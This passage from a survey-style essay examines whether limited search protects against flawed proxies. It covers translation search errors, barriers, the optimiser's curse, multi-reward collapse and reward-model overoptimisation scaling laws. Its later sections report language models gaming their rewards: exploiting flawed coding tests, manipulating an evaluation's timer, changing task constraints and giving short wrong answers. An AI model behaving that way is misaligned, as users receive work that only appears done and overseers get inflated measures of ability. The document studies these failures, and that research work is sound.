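For just over half the sentences, the model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Keeping 100 candidates instead of 10 during the search took ten times as long and reduced search errors only to 53.6%, but even this partial improvement lowered the BLEU score because the translations became too short.

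An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 60%. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation consists only of the marker that ends a sentence, so it is more probable if the model gives that marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start. With 40 tokens, the good translation's probability falls to about 1 in 750 million. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search still discards an empty translation immediately if ten other tokens are more likely than the marker at the first position.

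Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such translation models need "just the right amount" of search error, which they find highly unsatisfactory. Their result fits the restraint argument's conclusion well, because a limited search produced useful translations while a perfect search often returned an empty one.

However, beam search missed empty translations because it never compares partial translations of different lengths, not because the problem is NP-hard. Checking the empty translation takes a single step of the model, the least of any output. The exact search tried the end marker first at every position, and it ran fast enough to need no time limit. A different shortcut could have found the empty translations without using more computation than beam search.

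Stahlberg and Byrne then restricted the length of the translations. This made the exact search much slower, so they reported most of these results for the 48.3% of sentences on which it finished.

| Search | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 37.0 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 |
| Exact, same length as the beam search result | 37.0 |
| Exact, same length as the human translation | 37.9 |

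When the length was fixed, exact search was no worse than beam search, and with the right length it was slightly better. Ruling out very short translations was not enough, because with a minimum of a quarter of the source sentence's length, many results were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. The damage therefore came from one specific error in the proxy, which scored short outputs too highly. When fixing the length prevented that error from affecting the result, the highest-scoring translation was as good as the one beam search found. This counts against the idea that extreme scores are harmful in themselves.

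Improving the proxy also helped. A larger, more carefully tuned model gave its highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, about half the rate of the standard model.

### The most likely reply of a language model

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used the same kind of exact search to find the most likely reply to each of 1,000 instructions in language models with 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA-7B, which had no training in following instructions, that reply was empty in 70.7% of cases. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on examples of full replies. Some of the non-empty replies were also bad. Alpaca's most likely reply to 46 of the prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt.

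Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model's most likely reply can be bad. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and in a small share ε of the training data one of 10 bad outputs replaces the abstract. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs are the most likely once ε exceeds about 10/2¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third.

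If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that uses ordinary sampling will write a bad abstract once in a trillion attempts, while an exact maximiser will write one every time. In this case, the restraint argument is right about the difference between ordinary and extreme optimisation.

Extreme outputs can also be better than ordinary ones. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine a model trained on 100-word stories that were perfect until each word was given a 10% chance of acquiring a spelling mistake. An ordinary sample has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Yet the most likely stories have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

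Their experiments with fixed lengths agree with the translation results. In a translation model and a story-writing model, the most likely output of a given length was nearly always fluent, as long as the length left room for a full sentence. Exact search was too slow beyond 12 tokens, so for longer outputs they used a classifier to steer an approximate search away from bad replies. This search found more probable outputs than ordinary beam search did, and human raters preferred them, so more optimisation improved the results once the search avoided the known errors.

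If a model's most probable answer is bad because the task has many good answers, the problem should disappear in tasks with only one good answer. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) had already tested such a task in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*. Their models had to produce the right grammatical form of a word, such as the German plural "Brüder" from "Bruder", in 90 languages. With a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, greedy search missed the most probable answer in only 0.68% of cases, and the most probable answer was never empty. Replacing greedy search with exact search raised accuracy from 90.34% to 90.37%. Exact search can take exponential time in the worst case, but here it finished quickly because the model usually put most of its probability on one answer.

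The exceptions came from languages with very little data. An older type of model, trained on just 56 examples from the West African language Zarma, preferred an empty answer for 81.25% of its test words. Forster and colleagues could not tell whether ambiguity or a shortage of data was the main cause of the problem in translation.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and measure what happens when a search maximises the probability a model assigns to its output. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to maximise a reward. Repeating the experiments with a reward model would require a different search method, because the exact search relies on the score falling with every token, whereas a reward can rise or fall as a reply gets longer.

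### Barriers

The fourth premise of the restraint argument, that a limited search ends among ordinary outcomes, does not follow from the search being limited, because an outcome can fall well short of the maximum and still be extraordinary. Suppose 300 features each independently add 1 to the proxy when present. A random outcome scores about 150. An optimiser that reaches 270 is 10% short of the maximum, but only about one outcome in 10⁴⁹ scores that high.

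For the premise to hold, something has to stop the search early, and a barrier can do this. A barrier is a set of changes that raise the score only when the optimiser makes them together. Suppose that the features a, b, c and d have the following proxy:

proxy = 3a + 3d − b − c + 6bc

The 6bc term is misspecified because b and c do not interact, so the true utility is 3a + 3d − b − c.

| Features present | Proxy | True utility |
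|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 3 | 3 |
| a, d | 6 | 6 |
| a, b, d | 5 | 5 |
| a, c, d | 5 | 5 |
| a, b, c, d | 10 | 4 |

A local search that changes one feature at a time adds a and d and reaches a proxy score of 6. Adding either b or c alone would lower the score to 5, so the search stops there, at the outcome with the highest true utility, even though the proxy is wrong. A search that can change two features at once adds b and c, which raises the proxy score from 6 to 10 but lowers true utility from 6 to 4.

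A wider barrier requires more changes at once. If crossing a barrier requires changing w of n features, a search that tries every set of w features has to check n!/(w!(n − w)!) sets. The table shows the number of sets for 300 features.

| Changes needed together | Sets to check | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.3 microseconds |
| 2 | 44,850 | 45 microseconds |
| 4 | 331 million | 0.3 seconds |
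| 6 | 963 billion | 16 minutes |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 17 days |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 44 years |

A reward model is much slower to evaluate than a short formula. At 1,000 checks a second, getting past a barrier of four changes would already take nearly four days.

Random sampling also takes more attempts as barriers widen. If a language model includes each necessary feature in 10% of its replies, independently of the others, then on average two of them appear together in one reply in 100, and six in one reply in a million. These combinations would be more common if the features were positively correlated, as confidence and flattery might be.

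Large errors tend to have narrow barriers. Suppose that each feature in a group lowers the proxy by 1 and that each pair in the group mistakenly adds a bonus. With a bonus of 6, two features together are enough to raise the proxy. With a bonus of 0.5, it takes six, because five features subtract 5 and their ten pairs add 5 back. Small errors can still add up to a large one behind a wide barrier. If the group has 20 features and the bonus is 0.5, including all of them subtracts 20 from the proxy but adds 95 in mistaken bonuses.

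A barrier can also exist in a problem that is not NP-hard. In both of these examples the only interactions are complements, so the minimum-cut method finds the highest proxy score in polynomial time, however wide the barrier is. The barrier would therefore not restrain an optimiser that used a better algorithm, even if P ≠ NP. Some errors have no barrier in front of them. For example, a simple sweep through the features could reach the maximum of the flawed proxy for the four-feature reply.

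Like hardness, a barrier keeps an optimiser away from real benefits as well as errors. If b and c really added 6 when they occurred together, the outcome with all four features would have a true utility of 10, but the search that changes one feature at a time would still stop at 6.

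## How approximate search finds wrongly specified interaction terms

A search that improves the proxy by one small change at a time can reach a wrongly specified interaction term if it doesn't have to accept a lower proxy score along the way.

### Rare combinations leave little evidence

Thirty yes/no features have 30 single weights, 435 pair weights and 4,060 triple weights, and developers have to estimate all of them from the same ratings. If each feature appears in 5% of replies, independently of the others, about 5,000 out of 100,000 rated replies contain any given feature, about 250 contain any given pair, and only 12 or 13 contain any given triple.

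Suppose also that ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. In a least-squares fit with terms of up to k features, the typical error in the weight of a k-feature term is 1/√(100,000 × 0.0475ᵏ), where 0.0475 is 5% × 95%. The last column of the table gives the expected largest overestimate among all terms of that size.

| Term | Number of terms | Rated replies with the combination | Typical error in a weight | Largest overestimate |
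|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 30 | 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Pair | 435 | 250 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Triple | 4,060 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 1.1 |

The typical error for a triple is about 20 times the error for a single feature. The largest overestimate increases by an even larger factor, because there are many more triples than single features.

A reward model is a neural network that takes text as input and extrapolates from common combinations of features to rare ones, rather than fitting these weights one by one. This can remove much of the random error, but it can also leave out real interactions. In the four-feature reply, a model that only added the separate effects of confidence and flattery would miss their interaction of −5.

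Checking the proxy against ordinary replies does not reveal such errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers proxies that correlate with true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. An output that the reference policy never produces can have an arbitrarily low true reward without affecting the correlation.

### Training makes rare combinations common

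Suppose three of the 5% features are each worth 1 to the user, but combining all three in a reply subtracts 5. The true utility of that reply is −2, whereas a reply with only two of them is worth 2. The proxy has the right weight for each feature but omits the interaction.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for this proxy multiplies the odds of each feature by exp(1/β). The features remain independent, so the share of replies with all three is the cube of the share with a given feature.

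| | Replies with a given feature | Replies with all three | Average proxy score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.25 | 74% | 41% | 2.23 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3.00 | −1.99 |

The harmful combination goes from one reply in 8,000 to nearly every reply, although the proxy gives no bonus for it. The proxy rewards each feature separately, so training makes each one more common, and the combination becomes more common as a result. True utility rises at first because replies with two good features are still rare, and replies with three are rarer.

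Computational hardness offers no protection here. The true utility has an interaction term but the proxy has none, so the proxy belongs to the easiest class to maximise, in which an optimiser can decide on each feature separately. This would still be true with 300 features and thousands of omitted conflicts.

Language models can also drift towards outputs that nobody would think to rate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes policies that repeat rare tokens because quirks in the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores.

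### The optimiser's curse

A proxy whose errors average zero for each option can still overrate, on average, the option it ranks first. Suppose three replies are all worth 0, and the proxy independently scores each one +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest score is +1 unless all three are −1, which happens one time in eight. The top-ranked reply's average score is therefore 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although its true value is 0.

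Smith and Winkler analysed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options are again worth 0, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment, meaning the winner's estimate minus its true value, is 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2, according to the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

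Disappointment falls as the gaps between the options' true values grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when successive true values are 1 apart. The decision-maker then picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of 3, the disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

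The curse alone does not make further optimisation harmful. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every option, options with higher scores still have higher true values on average. Further optimisation is riskier when the proxy is much less reliable for some options than for others, because the options it scores less reliably then get most of the extreme scores.

A commenter on the forum post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them read 60. All nine contained 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label got five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box held. Replies with rare combinations of features are like the nine boxes with unreliable labels.

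Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule, so that unreliable estimates move further towards the prior. Suppose someone knew that boxes usually hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors on the unreliable labels have a variance of 66.5. A good guess for the box labelled 60 is then

45 + (60 − 45) × 25/(25 + 66.5) ≈ 49

which is less than 50, so the exact box is the better choice.

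Another commenter asked what prior one should use. For interaction terms, a natural choice is a prior centred on zero, which means assuming that features do not interact until the ratings suggest otherwise. This shrinks both false bonuses and real conflicts, so with only a dozen relevant ratings, a harmful interaction may almost disappear from the proxy.

### A greedy search on the four-feature reply

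The flawed proxy for the four-feature reply was

proxy = 3a + 2b + c + 3d − 2bd + 2bc

where the last weight should have been −5. A greedy search starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the proxy most.

| Step | Change in proxy | Proxy | Change in true utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Add a (sources) | +3 | 3 | +3 | 3 |
| Add d (flags uncertainty) | +3 | 6 | +3 | 6 |
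| Add c (flattery) | +1 | 7 | +1 | 7 |
| Add b (confidence) | +2 | 9 | −5 | 2 |

After three additions, the search has reached the reply with the highest true utility. Adding confidence then gains 2 on its own, loses 2 because the reply flags uncertainty, and gains 2 from the wrong term, so the proxy score rises by 2 and the search continues. If the term had its true weight, adding confidence would lower the score by 5 and the search would stop at the true optimum. In general, a search accepts a harmful change whenever the proxy overrates it by more than the true loss. Here the proxy overrates the change by 7, and the true loss is 5.

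This search had to evaluate only 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 possible additions. With 300 features, the same procedure needs at most 45,150 evaluations, but it may not find the best proxy score.

Under the flawed proxy, every reply except the one with all four features can be improved by a single change, so a local search ends at that reply wherever it starts. The true utility is harder to search. A reply that cites sources, sounds confident and flags uncertainty is worth 6, and no single change improves it, so a local search that starts there never finds the reply worth 7.

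Policy-gradient training does not add features one at a time, but it responds to the same gains, averaged over the replies it samples. If the features occur independently, the push towards confidence is proportional to

2 − 2P(d) + 2P(c)

where P(d) and P(c) are the shares of replies that flag uncertainty and that flatter. Suppose that 90% of replies flag uncertainty. When 10% of replies flatter the user, making a reply confident raises its proxy score by 0.4 on average and lowers its true utility by 0.3. When 90% flatter, the average gain on the proxy is 2.0 and the average true loss is 4.3. Training thus favours confidence more strongly as confidence becomes more harmful.

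### Approximate search in stereo vision

Researchers in computer vision have compared exact and approximate search on a real NP-hard objective for which they knew the right answer. Their algorithms were hand-designed, so the evidence is about approximate search in general, not trained models.

A stereo program estimates depth from two photographs taken from slightly different positions. Near objects shift more between the photographs than distant ones, so the program assigns a shift to every pixel, often from a list of between 16 and 60 possibilities. It looks for the assignment with the lowest energy:

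energy = sum over pixels of (colour mismatch) + λ × sum over neighbouring pixels of (penalty for different shifts)

This is a structured utility with the sign reversed, since lower energy is better. The penalties are pairwise interaction terms that express the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, and λ sets their strength. If there are only two possible shifts and the penalty is the same for every difference, the minimum-cut method finds the lowest energy exactly. With three or more shifts, the problem is NP-hard.

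In *Globally optimal solutions for energy minimization in stereo vision*, Meltzer, Yanover and Weiss (2005) nevertheless found the lowest possible energy for standard benchmark images in about 30 minutes. They used a form of belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly passes numerical messages between neighbouring pixels. They also derived easily checked conditions that guarantee the result is optimal, and the benchmark images typically met them.

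Faster approximate methods had already come close to Meltzer's optima. In *A Comparative Study of Energy Minimization Methods for Markov Random Fields*, Szeliski, Zabih and colleagues (2008) report that graph cuts gave energies between 0.018% and 3.6% above the optimum, and ordinary belief propagation between 3.4% and 30% above it.

Graph cuts is a local search with very large steps. In the version that performed best, the program picks one shift, uses a minimum cut to find the best set of pixels to switch to it, and repeats with the other shifts. A single step can change thousands of pixels, so the search can cross barriers that would stop a method that changes one pixel at a time. In Szeliski and colleagues' own tests, which also included photo editing and noise removal, the best method on each problem came within 1% of a proven lower bound, and often within 0.1%.

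The benchmark images come with correct depth maps, so Szeliski and colleagues could calculate the energy of the correct map, which was substantially higher than the lowest energy. Every method except the simplest, which changes one pixel at a time, easily found a map with lower energy than the correct one. This was still true when they left out the areas visible in only one photograph, which the energy function does not model.

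The approximate methods had therefore found solutions with lower energy than the right answer, though not the lowest possible. The exact optimum was no more accurate than the results of graph cuts or ordinary belief propagation. Szeliski and colleagues concluded that greater accuracy would depend on better energy functions, since better search was unlikely to add much.

However, the damage was mild. Graph cuts and belief propagation were part of almost all the leading stereo methods of the time, and their depth maps were much more accurate than earlier ones. Weaker search also gave worse results when the same algorithms stitched photographs into a panorama. The one-pixel method and two others left slices of people floating in the air, while the best methods produced few visible seams. The stereo comparison does not separate errors in the pairwise penalties from errors in the colour matching,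 so the interaction terms may have been only part of the problem.

### Rewards built from several parts

Developers of language models often build a proxy from separate rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined automatic checks, a learned reward model and a reward for length. Most studies of training with several objectives combine them into one number, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). If that number is a weighted sum, it has no interaction terms, so a wrong answer earns the same bonus for being short as a right one.

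In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested how two rewards affect each other. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a line from the real conversation, and the other measured whether the intent, such as asking a question or giving information, matched. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality.

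When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to these results to model quality as a function of both scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate peaks, so the best level of one reward depended on the level of the other. Training towards the joint peak gave better quality than training towards the separate peaks. But the joint peak was an estimate, at a point none of the original runs had reached, and the study covered only one small model and two rewards.

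Later experiments show more directly what happens when a sum omits an interaction. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 4, in 205 tokens, after training on correctness alone. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it answered 1, in eight tokens.

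Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a policy can guess, work out the answer, or do something useless. Let P = 1 if the answer is correct and A = 1 if it is short. One of their examples has the following outcomes.

| | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither | Average of P + A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Work it out | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 |

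Working out the answer is correct 91% of the time and guessing only 10%, yet guessing has the higher average reward. Li and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of GRPO, in which every step follows the average update, the policy ends up always guessing, whatever its starting point. They also calculate a case in which the policy starts by working out 45% of its answers and guessing 5%. At first it works out more of its answers and true reward rises, but then guessing takes over and true reward falls.

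Their remedy in effect adds an interaction term. A reward of P + λPA, with λ above zero, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Working out the answer then earns 0.81 more on average than guessing, whatever the value of λ. On a larger model, Qwen3-4B, this change raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%, and responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Giving brevity a lower weight in the sum only delayed the collapse. The remedy requires someone to identify which reward the others should depend on. Li and colleagues do this by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the policy least, which was correctness in all their tests.

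*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had switched to short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

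Such an answer scores 2 out of 3. An answer that is also correct scores 3, so wherever the model could have written one, a good answer still had the highest proxy score, and a perfect search would have found it. Training produced the worse answer because format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and once nearly all the sampled answers were wrong, there were few correct ones to learn from. The limits of the search caused the harm here, contrary to the restraint argument.

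The effect of this kind of sum varies by model. After training with fixed weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. Yuan and colleagues' method, which shifts weight during training towards rewards that lag behind, reached 60.7% and 18.6% respectively. For the Qwen model, though, the average of the accuracy, format and length scores was higher with fixed weights (75 against 67), so a developer who looked only at that average would have kept the less accurate model.

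Adding more components to a reward does not necessarily help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of five components, covering correctness, the grounding of its answers, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, the scores for good behaviour were still rising, but accuracy had begun to fall. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

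A rubric, which lists criteria for a good reply, can add many more components to the reward. A judge model marks which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those marks. Some failures come from the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports judges that gave high marks to empty assurances without any of the required content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce such exploitation by leaving out criteria at random during training, and measures the exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's.

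A stronger judge does not solve the whole problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges scored the trained model above the original when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared replies without it. The paper's explanation is that a policy can meet the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric leaves out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. A missing criterion could cause this even if the listed ones don't interact. The brevity experiments are better evidence about interaction terms, because Li and colleagues prevented most of the damage by combining the same two rewards differently.

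## Reward exploitation by language models under increasing optimisation

To find out when further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to measure true utility repeatedly as the proxy score rises, and asking people for every measurement is expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of people.

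### A reward model in place of people

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its scores as true utility. For each pair of replies, they labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores during optimisation. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

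One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which reply a small proxy ranked highest as the number of sampled replies grew.

| Draws | Highest-ranked reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a sentence about tornadoes | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

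Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, and further draws replaced it with wrong ones. Results on single questions like this are erratic, and the rise and fall are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it was an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gain in gold score, R:

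best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. In each formula, the αd term is a gain that grows steadily with d, and the β term is a loss that eventually outgrows it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The figures below come from the KL formula for best-of-n, with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 and gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

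| Draws | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, true utility starts to fall after 148 draws. The best of 148 replies is not exceptional, and NP-hardness does not prevent anyone from finding it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and returns to zero at d = 7.39, e (about 2.7) times as far from the original model as the peak.

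Going from the peak to losing the whole gain takes a far larger increase in computation with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n reaches its peak at 148 draws and loses its whole gain at 24 million. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that continued, a model would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak, and a developer could easily train for that long by mistake.

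The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 draws, and it also held when they tested it on new results with up to 60,000.

As with the optimiser's curse, normally distributed errors that are independent of true value would not produce a peak. Heavier-tailed errors could, but Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart's law, in which optimisation makes the replies less like those in the proxy's training data.

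### Later tests with newer models

Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons between replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for these methods. The study measured quality by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the replies with answers written by people. The curve with log d fitted these measurements with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

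Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They first proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). If p is 1%, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

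This limit applies to any optimiser, however much computation it has. A developer with few comparisons gains little from better search, because the comparisons contain too little information about which replies are good.

The simplified model also shows that a peak is avoidable in principle. If the proxy scores every reply at its expected true reward given the comparisons, then average proxy reward equals average true reward. Further optimisation can then stop helping, but it can't lower average true reward. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse relies on the same idea.

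Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern that each further gain requires many times more data. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. As in 2022, however, the experiment used a model's scores as the true reward.

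### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used questions with known answers and a deliberately poor proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes/no legal questions using GRPO. The reward was

proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

where each quantity was the number of standard deviations from the model's usual level, up to 3 in either direction. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. The researchers recorded true reward separately, as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

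During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Results on 320 test questions nevertheless show a large change in behaviour.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50% | 7% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 4% |
| No answer | 10% | 89% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Before training, right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, so a model that stopped answering lost very little true reward. A developer who looked only at the average could have missed that the model had become almost useless.

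Length was the main cause. The prompt asked for the answer at the end of the reply, and the software cut off every reply at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. In the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens, and many ended before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid answering. They prove that never answering is an optimal policy for this proxy, but in their proof a long reply that includes an answer scores just as well.

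Accuracy fell early in training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.007 at step 45, so the model had barely changed. The experiment covers one model and one training run, and few developers would choose such a crude reward, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how common the problem is.

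### Coding tasks with flawed tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding models with automatic tests. A program can pass a flawed test without doing what its user wants. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which researchers can check whether a solution works separately from the tests. For two of the models trained on these tasks, the true reward levelled off when cheating began, and for two others it dropped. Some models did not take up cheating.

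*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models exploit flaws in tasks that involve software tools. The table gives some of its results.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. The closely related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats this difference as only suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning increases exploitation, because it comes from a single family of models. The survey also warns against combining rates from different studies. A rate depends on how much opportunity the tasks offer for cheating, how many attempts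 the researchers make and what they count as an exploit.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported cases of leading models exploiting visible tests or manipulating an evaluation's timer. Counting such attempts as successes overstates a model's ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

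Cheating may be more common when the intended task is hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested recent coding models on difficult, unfamiliar software problems, in an environment designed to resist cheating. Nearly every model made some attempt to get the answer without working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. According to the paper, the models learned this during training on tasks where answers were accessible and kept doing it where they weren't. The tests did not include OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* likewise reports that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change task constraints, especially in the harder versions.

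One possible explanation is how GRPO works. Suppose a model solves a problem properly once in 1,000 attempts and passes the test through a flaw once in 50. A group of 16 attempts then has a 28% chance of containing an exploit but only a 1.6% chance of containing a proper solution. Most attempts that score are therefore exploits, so training mostly reinforces exploits. If the model could solve the problem half the time, each group would contain about eight proper solutions, and training would mostly reinforce those. On this account, a hard task encourages exploitation, contrary to the restraint argument.

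Exploits can be hard to carry out too. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, among solutions that passed the visible tests, cheating was less common on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. *Countdown-Code* suggests that harder problems are also harder to cheat on successfully. The important comparison is then between the difficulty of the exploit and that of the honest solution, which worst-case complexity theory does not settle for a particular task.

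### AlphaEvolve

The clearest example of approximate search with a flawed score comes from mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to look for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as the densest packing of a set of shapes. The system works in a loop:

1. The user writes an evaluator (also called a verifier), which is a program that gives each candidate a score.
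2. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of candidate programs and selects some of the best.
3. A language model rewrites the selected programs to produce new ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, and scores the result.
5. The programs with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

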